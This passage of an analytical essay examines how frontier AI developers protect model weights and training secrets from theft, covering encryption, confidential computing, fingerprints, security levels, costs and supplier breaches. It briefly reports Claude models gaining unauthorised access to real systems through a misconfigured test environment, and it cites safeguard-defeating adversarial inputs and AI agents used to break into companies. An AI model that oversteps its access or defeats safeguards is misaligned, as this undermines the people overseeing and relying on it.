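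It is hard to tell how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA called them a "significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other US bodies that recent advances in AI do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to encryption. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said the government had briefed his company and that "it's a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Outside experts said the warning did not mean anyone had broken current encryption.

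A foreign intelligence agency that stole one of these discoveries could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. It may already hold some of that data, because intelligence agencies collect encrypted messages they cannot yet read in the hope of reading them later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

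The NSA wants organisations to move quickly to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. Upgrading protects new messages but not old ones that a foreign agency has already copied, so nobody could reverse the loss of either the method or the messages. Most of the victims would be outside the company that lost the discovery.

A discovery of this kind could be far smaller than a model. If it fits on a few pages, hardware that slows the removal of data will not stop a thief. A developer can still reduce what a thief would gain by warning the people who maintain vulnerable systems before any theft happens. If they upgrade a system early, the thief cannot read it in future. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that agencies can't fix immediately. This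 is an example of the resilience approach, which works here because defenders already have a replacement for the encryption at risk.

### Making a stolen copy less useful

Stolen weights are dangerous because they work without the developer, so one defence is to make them depend on something the thief doesn't have, such as an encryption key. A thief who copies an encrypted file without the key can't use it. In 2024 the NSA advised organisations to encrypt model weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a separate device that stores keys and uses them on demand, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024).

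A computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder with enough control of an ordinary server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by keeping the data in a protected area of the processor. The key holder releases the key only after the chip proves that it is genuine and running approved software. The slowdown appears to be small. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical requests to language models, and almost none for the largest models they tried.

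In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. On AMD processors, they recovered secret signing keys from software running inside the protected area. The attack requires physical access to a server, so confidential computing is still useful against a remote hacker, but it offers less protection against a corrupt data-centre employee or a state that can get an agent into the building. It also fails if an intruder takes over the approved software, because the key holder will then release the key to a compromised system.

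Developers could also tie a model to particular chips, so that even decrypted weights are useless on any others. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, trained image classifiers around a secret key that an approved chip would contain. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73 to 80%. An attempt to repair the models through further training also failed.

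That is encouraging, but an image classifier is tiny compared with a frontier model, and a state could put far more data and computing power into a repair. A large developer also runs its models on huge numbers of chips, often from several manufacturers and in rented buildings. If all the chips share one key, a thief needs to extract it only once, but giving each group of chips its own key means preparing and managing many versions of the model. The method also helps only if the thief finds the locked version.

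Fingerprints help a developer recognise its model after a theft. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 language models to give a particular answer to a secret phrase. The models still gave that answer after further training on other material. If a developer suspects that a rival is selling access to a stolen model, it can send the phrase and look for the answer. A developer that puts a different fingerprint in each customer's copy could also identify the customer who leaked one.

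A determined thief can often defeat these marks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting methods and frequently prevented identification while keeping the model useful. Even a perfect fingerprint works only if the developer can query the suspect model. A company that sells a stolen model to the public exposes it to such queries, but an intelligence agency that uses one privately does not, so fingerprints are most useful in a lawsuit.

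Encryption is the only one of the three methods that a developer can rely on today, and it protects stored copies much better than running ones. None of the three helps protect algorithmic secrets, because an engineer has to read an idea to use it.

### How quickly a stolen model dates

The main objection to treating stolen weights as a lasting disaster is that AI models go out of date quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, anyone will soon be able to download a model about as good as the stolen one, so it may seem excessive to slow down research for years to protect a four-month lead.

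Suppose a thief copies the world's best closed model on the day of its release. At first, the thief has a model that the public can't download. After four months, anyone can download an open model of about the same general ability for free, and the thief has lost most of the advantage over everyone else. After twelve months, the best closed models are about twelve months ahead of the stolen one and the best open models are about eight months ahead, so a free open model would serve the thief better for general work.

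The LLaMA leak fits this pattern. Less than five months later, Meta published a better model, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use it. By then few people had any reason to want the leaked version.

Still, the thief's lead can last longer than four months. The four months start on the day of release, so someone who steals a nearly finished checkpoint three months before release has about seven months before open models catch up. Epoch's figure is also an estimate of general ability, and an open model that matches a closed one overall may be well behind it at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. The gap also changes over time; in late 2024, Epoch put it at about a year.

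The estimate also assumes that developers of strong open models keep publishing them. If some developers decided their next model was too dangerous to release, a stolen model of similar ability would keep its value for longer. That could easily happen with the models whose theft would matter most.

More importantly, some of the harm lasts after the advantage has gone. Four months is long enough to break into many companies, and an attacker who steals a hospital's records in that time still has them afterward. A disease released with the model's help would not disappear when a better model came out. The length of the window limits how many such attacks a thief can attempt, but not how long the harm from each one lasts.

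A thief can also use a stolen model to do AI research. If we assume the model doubles a laboratory's speed for four months, the laboratory ends up four months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and it keeps the results after discarding the model. A laboratory short of chips would gain less, because it couldn't run many more experiments however quickly the model generated ideas for them. Any laboratory would also gain less from a model it could already use through an ordinary subscription, so the danger is greatest with a model that its developer uses internally but has not released.

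The last harm comes from the missing safeguards, since a thief can train away the model's refusals and work unobserved. Supporters of the objection can fairly reply that anyone can do the same to an open model, so this advantage also fades once an open model has the same dangerous abilities. But a thief can also use the weights to find inputs that defeat the safeguards, and some of those inputs may work on related models that the developer still offers to the public. Zou, Wang and colleagues found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that inputs designed using open models also worked on several commercial ones.

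The objection therefore holds for old models but is much weaker for new ones. A developer could reasonably relax its protection of a model that open models have overtaken and spend the effort on unreleased models and late checkpoints. It should be slower to relax its protection of secrets such as training methods, which may benefit a thief long after the models that first used them are obsolete.

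A rival can also get part of the benefit without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, and it may be able to collect those outputs as an ordinary paying customer. Researchers at Stanford University demonstrated this in March 2023 with a model called Alpaca. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 example answers and spent less than $100 on computing power to train the smallest LLaMA model on them. Alpaca behaved much like OpenAI's model in a small comparison.

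Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style well enough to impress human judges. But on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, they closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, whereas a rival who distils it must collect examples of each ability and still needs a good model to start from.

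Better examples make distillation more effective. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer, are especially useful because they contain the intermediate steps, so developers often hide them. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw in how OpenAI's systems compress long conversations. The security company Xint said the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival's model. A developer can fix a flaw like this and close the accounts of customers who exploit it, but a rival keeps the outputs it has already collected.

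## Whether strong security can be added later

If unreleased models and late checkpoints are the most damaging things to lose, a developer needs strong protection from the day it has them. The strongest protection takes years to build, so a developer that starts only once it has a dangerous model must keep that model behind weaker defences until the new ones are ready. Strengthening the defences later does not recover a copy stolen in the meantime.

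A developer could close the gap by putting off training the model until the protection was ready. Slow security work would then delay the model rather than leave it underprotected. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to do this, and any company in a close race has reasons to carry on. The case for starting early is therefore strongest if developers are unlikely to wait.

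### Choices that cannot be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. Nobody can restore a wild area after someone builds on it, but an owner who leaves it alone can still build later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes leaving the land alone more valuable if the owner expects to learn more about what it is worth. Economists call the extra value "option value".

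Suppose that building on a forest is worth 10, and that keeping it is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. If the owner has to decide now, building is better, because keeping the forest is worth only 9 on average. But an owner who can learn the true value next year will build if it is 4 and keep the forest if it is 14. Waiting is then worth 12 on average (halfway between 10 and 14), ignoring any loss from the delay. The owner gains from waiting even if they don't mind risk, because they can use what they learn.

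A developer that starts with strong security for a powerful model can relax it later if the model turns out to be harmless. But if security is weak and someone steals the model, the developer can't get it back, and the model may turn out to be dangerous.

The same reasoning can also favour waiting to learn more, because money spent on the wrong protection can't be recovered either. A developer might build a shielded data centre and then find that the main threat is a bribed employee, or that a new kind of chip has made the design obsolete. Protecting too late and building the wrong protection are both hard to reverse, so the developer has to compare how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

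Developers could build the wrong thing, because nobody has settled the designs. Thiergart and colleagues call their SL5 standard a preliminary draft. They don't know whether encryption can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. The first public draft of NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) came out only in July. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 standard and a third framework for AI data centres.

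### A worked example

Invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose a security upgrade takes two years to build, and a dangerous model will arrive in one, two or four years, with equal chance. Each year, the risk that someone steals the model is 20% without the upgrade and 5% with it. A theft causes a loss of 50 units. The upgrade costs the same to build now or later, but once running it also needs yearly upkeep, which includes any slowdown in research.

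| The model arrives after | Years exposed if work starts then | Years exposed if work starts now | Extra years of upkeep from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 years | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

A developer that starts now finishes in year two, whenever the model arrives. If it waits until the model arrives in year four, it finishes in year six, so starting now would have meant four more years of upkeep.

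Each year of exposure adds 15 percentage points to the risk of losing 50 units, an expected loss of 7.5 units. Starting now avoids 1.67 years of exposure on average, saving about 12.5 units. It also requires 2.33 extra years of upkeep, so starting now is worthwhile if upkeep is less than about 5.4 units a year.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The case for early security is weaker if the developer can recover more after a theft or if the danger could arrive later. If the developer could recover half the loss, starting now would save only 6.25 units, and it would be worthwhile only if upkeep stayed below a limit of about 2.7 units a year. If the last possible arrival date were ten years away instead of four, starting now would still save 12.5 units but would require 4.3 extra years of upkeep, so the limit would be about 2.9 units a year.

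The chance of building the wrong thing has a similar effect. If construction costs 10 units and the upgrade has a one-in-four chance of proving useless, the expected saving falls to about 9.4 units and the developer wastes an average of 2.5 units on construction. The expected net saving is then about 6.9 units, or about 2.9 for each extra year of upkeep.

The developer could also build the slow parts now, over 18 months, and leave the last six months of work until the model arrives. Average exposure would be two-thirds of a year, so the developer would save 10 of the possible 12.5 units, with only 1.33 extra years of upkeep. If upkeep cost 4 units a year, this plan would be about 4.7 units better than waiting, while building everything now would be only 3.2 units better. If upkeep cost less than 2.5 units a year, building everything now would be the best option. The calculation assumes that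 unfinished defences cost nothing to maintain and that the last stage takes six months.

The groups working on SL5 recommend something close to the middle course. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has published a proposal for the US government to develop the necessary tools without deploying all of them immediately.

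### How long the highest levels take

In 2024, RAND thought that developers could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outside experts to test the company's defences by attacking them. RAND expected measures against the most capable attackers to take much longer, for example five years. It gave no separate figure for SL4, but its examples of work to begin soon included an SL4 measure, physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

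RAND generally advised developers to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next. But it said a developer that needs to rise several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures while still working on the easier ones.

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the SL5 standard. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the group wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. She thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years, and that the effort was "probably about three years late" but could still succeed.

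The group's target is now 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if both projects keep to schedule, the protection could arrive after the first model that needs it. Anthropic's July 2027 deadline for its main security goal could also come too late.

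RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more hopeful. It describes an SL5 facility for running finished models and concludes that developers or governments could build one today with proven technology. Its features include data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. This is an advance on 2024, when RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. But the facility would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, which suits emergency services or national security better than a research team that changes its code every day. RAND recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

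A small secure facility could also make late protection easier. IFP suggests building pilot sites that could take in a model if its developer discovers only after training that it needs strong protection. The site would have to exist already, and the developer would still have to move the model there before anyone stole it.

### What is hard to retrofit

Buildings are the clearest example of why strong security can be hard to add later. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy nearby can use to recover information, so an SL5 site needs radio shielding, filtered power and secure entrances. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) found that, outside classified sites, existing data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against this kind of spying. A developer that follows today's standards may therefore have to rebuild later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*,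 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues more generally that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper, and that adding them afterwards is sometimes impossible. Companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and much of what they build now could need security features added later.

Chips also take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can deny other parts of the computer access to their memory, even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the machine. They found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relied on the computer's main processor for some of this protection. A developer that doesn't ask for a feature while the manufacturer is designing a chip must wait for a later generation.

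The SL5 standard would also affect how developers train their models. It would keep each protected set of weights in a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Larger transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. A developer that spreads one training run across several distant data centres might find this unworkable, and Thiergart and colleagues admit they don't know how to solve the problem. They give the speculative example of carrying updates between sites once a day.

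Staff are easier to move than buildings, but vetting them carefully takes time, and restricting what they can see doesn't protect secrets they have already seen. An intruder may also have copied files before the new defences were in place, without the developer knowing.

By contrast, a developer can add many of the measures at SL1 to SL3 fairly quickly, and RAND's one-year list consists largely of these. The timing argument is therefore much stronger for defences against states than for basic security. A developer with weak basic security has little excuse for waiting and cannot blame the long lead times of SL5.

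### Where developers stood in 2026

The Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, relied on two unnamed people. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Brianna Rosen, who is now research director at IAPS and has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither had fully reached SL3. newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the article, notes that the rating is an estimate of how well the companies could resist an attack, not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

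Earlier estimates were similar. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on some SL4 measures, and that others were far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on Substack, put frontier developers at roughly SL3. Different people made these estimates without a common test, so comparing them can't measure progress precisely, but none puts any developer fully at SL4.

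Anthropic's own account supports this. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged a weakness against sophisticated insiders as well as state-backed hackers, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic said it was investing in stronger protection. Its admission is better evidence than a rating from unnamed sources, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

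Anthropic's risk report also describes a less sophisticated breach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took weights or customer data. The contractors could use the models but not copy them, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route. The delay would have mattered far more if the flaw had exposed the weights.

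### Late correction at OpenAI

The most detailed account of a developer trying to catch up is about OpenAI. In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation into security warnings by OpenAI employees, some of which dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

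The five people said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company also stored much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models, and that OpenAI did not always check the changes for security problems. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk that China could infiltrate the company, and later shared it with some board members.

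OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job".

The people who described the warnings are anonymous, and someone who gave a warning may overstate how clear it was. Still, an outside test supports part of their account. Hacktron AI, a security company, said that three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They also reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred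 intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. The old arrangement therefore became more dangerous as AI improved, even if OpenAI changed nothing.

OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. One source said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux ordered the move. After Reuters asked for comment on its investigation, OpenAI announced plans for another "internal security sprint".

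If the source is right, a large developer can redirect a lot of labour to security within weeks once its leaders decide to. But the decision came nearly four years after the first reported warnings. We also don't know how much the engineers have achieved. They can separate repositories, tighten access and test sandboxes, but they can't quickly replace chips or buildings, or take back information that employees and intruders have already read.

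Anthropic also made changes after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment run by another company had given the models access to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out on 31 August, a month after Anthropic reported the incidents.

RAND's SL4 requires a security team with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and a developer may be able to meet this requirement quickly by hiring. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that developers were recruiting former intelligence staff, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA.

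### What early security costs

The strongest measures would change how researchers work every day. Under the SL5 standard, any code that runs on systems with direct access to protected weights must first pass tests and receive a digital signature, so researchers would have to wait to try a small change. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could be secure only if no more than a few dozen people had access to them. Others thought such a limit was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested that better software for using the weights without copying them could reduce the conflict between security and research.

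Thiergart said that developers would become prohibitively unproductive if they divided information as strictly as secret US government programmes do. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and she thought the government's clearance process was too slow for the industry. She also said that moving engineers to remote data centres would be difficult because none of them want to live in the desert.

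Isolation has a more direct commercial cost. Customers reach a model through the internet, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. A developer could keep its most dangerous models for internal use, but it would give up the income from selling access to them. RAND's version of SL5 also puts security ahead of keeping a service running, so engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

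Rosen, who supports stronger security, accepts that it would make developers less competitive and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal. Security measures required by law could have wider effects. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn that overly strict rules could limit innovation, keep small companies out and weaken the United States against foreign competitors. They still think strict standards may be justified if officials expect AI to cause catastrophic harm.

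Many of these burdens begin only when a developer turns on the strongest measures, so preparing those measures without deploying them is attractive. IFP says that this approach does not in itself slow AI progress. That is a little optimistic, because engineers who are preparing isolated systems can't do other work. Anthropic postponed its own work on isolation in May for this reason. But preparing should still disrupt research much less than working under SL5 for years before any model needs it.

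### What only governments can supply

A developer can pay for guards, shielding and engineers, but it can't give itself the powers of a state. The SL5 standard divides staff into five levels of trust, and the highest levels involve interviews with employees and their references. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the strongest version of government clearance that a private company can achieve. They don't know whether it is enough, and suggest that proper vetting may need classified contracts or new legal powers.

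Mitch and colleagues recommend giving developers more access to government vetting, threat intelligence and penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in. A government agency can test a developer against methods that no private company has. IFP proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and deception of employees.

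Governments may also bear some of the largest expenses. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and wants the government to own them, with private partners helping to run them. It proposes a feasibility study, then small prototypes, then construction. The whole effort would need two to three years of coordination among agencies with different budgets and priorities.

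This weakens the case for asking one developer to reach SL5 alone, however early it starts. It also means a government needs to offer help before a dangerous model exists. If staff vetting requires a new law, a developer could finish its shielded building before it has staff it can safely allow inside.

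## Whether one weak developer undoes the others' security

Even if one developer has a shielded building and vetted staff, a thief who wants a powerful model can try a competitor. If several developers have models of similar ability, the thief needs to steal only one, and the developer with the weakest protection is the easiest target. This is the main argument for uniform security, meaning the same minimum protection at every frontier developer.

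### Why the weakest protection matters most

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed the general problem in 1983, using the example of a low, round island. Each family owns a slice of land that reaches the coast and builds a sea wall along its own stretch. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the other families gain nothing by building theirs higher. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

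The economist Hal Varian applied the idea of free riding (leaving others to pay for something everyone shares) to computer systems in a 2004 paper on system reliability. He showed that whoever has the least to gain from security, relative to what it costs them, sets the level of security for everyone.

Suppose an upgrade costs each of five developers 4 units and keeps dangerous models away from thieves only if all five install it. Four developers would each gain 6 units from the lower risk. The fifth has less to lose and would gain only 3, so it refuses, and the other four then have no reason to pay either. If all five had paid, they would have gained 27 units in total for a cost of 20, and the public would have gained too. Because developers have little reason to count the public's gain, they may turn down a worthwhile upgrade even when all five value it equally.

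Hirshleifer thought people would free ride less in this situation than with most shared goods, because a family that neglects its wall floods its own house. If all five developers stood to gain 6 units, each would have a reason to pay if it trusted the others to pay too. Inspections that create this trust could therefore help a lot. A small subsidy might also persuade a reluctant developer such as the fifth, which needs only slightly more than 1 unit.

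Unlike the islanders, an AI developer with strong security keeps its own weights, secrets and customer data even if a thief robs a competitor, so it has a commercial reason to protect itself whatever the others do. The weakest link matters mainly because of the danger to the public, who may suffer as much from one developer's stolen model as from another's.

### Five developers and a thief

Suppose five developers each face an independent 5% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that all five avoid theft is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, which leaves a 22.6% chance of at least one theft.

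If four developers reduce their risk to 1% while the fifth lets its own rise to 20%, the chance of at least one theft is 23.2%. The public is slightly worse off than before, despite the four companies' expensive work. If all five had reached 1%, the chance would have been 4.9%.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so what happens at one developer doesn't change the odds at another. A real thief may study all five and attack only the weakest. The last column below gives the chance that such a thief, making one attempt a year, succeeds.

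| Yearly risk at each developer | Chance of at least one theft, independent attempts | Chance of theft, one thief who picks the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 5% | 22.6% | 5% |
| Four at 1%, one at 20% | 23.2% | 20% |
| All five at 1% | 4.9% | 1% |

The weak developer matters much more if a thief can choose which developer to attack. If the attempts are independent, the other four developers' improvements still reduce the risk, because the chance of a theft would have been 34.8% if those four had stayed at 5%. But further improvements by them would help little. Even perfect security at all four would leave a 20% risk, whereas getting the fifth developer back to 5% would reduce the total risk to 8.7%.

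The example also assumes that the five models are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that stealing any of the other four developers' leading models would do 100 units of harm, but stealing the weak developer's older model would do only 10. If every developer has a 5% chance of theft each year, the expected harm is 20.5 units a year. If the four have a 1% chance and the weak one has a 20% chance, it falls to 6. If stealing any of the five models would do 100 units of harm, the same changes would reduce the expected harm only from 25 units a year to 24.

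The weakest-link argument therefore applies mainly to companies whose models are close in ability. Several companies are this close, and their ranking changes quickly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, two weeks after its previous model, and the new model took first place on a benchmark index. The argument is weaker for algorithmic secrets, since a spy who wants one company's training methods may not settle for another's.

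### Shared suppliers

Attempts also stop being independent when developers rely on the same outside companies. If all five developers each have a 1% chance of a theft, as in the best case above, sharing a supplier that has a 5% chance of letting a thief into all of them roughly doubles the chance of at least one theft, from 4.9% to 9.7%. A developer can reduce this extra risk only by choosing its suppliers more carefully, giving them less access, or detecting intruders who come in through them.

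Two breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 illustrate how far the damage from one supplier can spread. Fireworks runs open-weight models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers, though it is not a frontier developer. It discovered the first breach on 6 October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known criminal group stole billing information and credentials from a limited number of customer accounts. The attackers got in with an employee's credentials, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026).

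The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through the provider and took more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the intruder accessed tens of thousands of files. The compromised material included some customers' model weights and datasets. Although Fireworks could replace the stolen credentials, those customers cannot recall copies of their models.

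Several well-known companies were among the victims:

- Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that someone stole personal data such as their addresses and driving licence numbers, according to the business news site Inc. Russia.
- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost the text of some customers' conversations with its AI. The text included any passwords that people had pasted in. Notion's staff first thought the intruder had reached only artificial test data, and it took six days to confirm what was missing, according to ua.news' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).
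- Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, had given Fireworks an access key. Inc. Russia reports that the attacker obtained the key, then used other exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension, or add-on program.

The Cursor case is the most worrying of these because the attacker used a breach at a supplier to threaten people who may never have heard of that supplier.

Frontier developers have the same weakness. On 26 October, The Washington Post reported, relying on a draft of Cathedral's own report, that the security startup had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was working within a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws in those systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that Cathedral's human researchers failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in, which took them less than 12 hours. The agents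 exploited flaws in ordinary business software from other companies. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and failing to disclose all its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

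Both companies have an interest in how people see the breach. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI security to the US government, so a frightening report is good advertising. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post as an outsider. He thought they were serious and that Anthropic could have done much better, but said connecting outside software is a huge problem for every company.

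OpenAI has had similar trouble. Hacktron's researchers broke into the company in July, then reported the initial flaw to both OpenAI and Discourse, which makes the software for OpenAI's public forum, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. In November 2025, an attacker stole names and email addresses of OpenAI's developer customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

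Infobae usefully describes each AI developer as two companies, one that builds models under tight security and another that pays salaries and sends messages with the same software as ordinary businesses. But the second company also holds some of the first one's secrets. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both do most of their work on Slack. An intruder who reads engineers' messages there could learn how to train a better model without accessing the weights.

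In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, Anthropic advises other organisations to hold their suppliers to the same expectations as themselves. A common standard for AI developers would leave much of the danger unaddressed if it didn't cover suppliers.

### The case against one standard

A uniform security standard would be hardest for small developers to afford, because many security costs hardly depend on a company's size. A developer with 50 employees needs someone watching its systems at night just as one with 5,000 does. If the rules drove small developers out of business, the survivors would face less competition. But a small company with a very dangerous model is still an attractive target. Subsidising its security, or letting it keep the model in a shared secure facility, would make more sense than exempting it from the standard.

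Models also differ in how much harm they could do. A company that makes a modest translation model shouldn't have to guard it against foreign intelligence agencies, and even a leading developer has many models that nobody would go to much trouble to steal. A standard based on a model's abilities avoids requiring needless protection, but developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic found.

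A common standard could make all developers less safe if it led them to buy the same security product. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, but an attacker who gained control of such an update could cause a similar crash on purpose.

AI companies are already building on shared designs. One is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that, two years later, researchers at Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol, many of them still unfixed. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Flaws in software that uses the protocol are weaker evidence against shared designs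 than a flaw in the protocol itself would be.

Regulators can avoid most of this problem by specifying which attackers a developer must withstand and letting it choose how. RAND's levels start from the attacker, although they also list particular measures. The drawback is that checking whether a company's own design would stop a spy is much harder for an inspector than checking whether it has installed a particular device.

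Open-weight developers are the hardest to fit into a single security standard, because the weights they release don't need protecting. Open-weight models also limit the weakest-link argument, since a thief has no need to steal a model that is no better than one available for free.

But these developers still have things to protect, including customer data, training methods and unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, said it made K3.1 Pro worse at cyberattacks than its training process would allow because it did not want to publish weights that would advance AI's ability to carry them out. If Moonshot can train a more dangerous model than the one it publishes, its training methods need protection even though its released weights don't.

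Together, these objections are a good reason not to impose identical measures on every company, but a much weaker reason to let one developer protect a leading model less well than its competitors protect theirs.

### Ways to reach a common floor

Companies have mostly relied on voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to invest in protecting their unreleased model weights from cyberattacks and insiders, but they did not agree on a level of security. Individual frameworks such as Anthropic's are more specific, but a company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Voluntary promises also don't constrain the developers most likely to have the weakest security, because a company that doesn't want to spend money on security can refuse to sign or promise very little.

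The European Union has come closer to a common requirement. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must:

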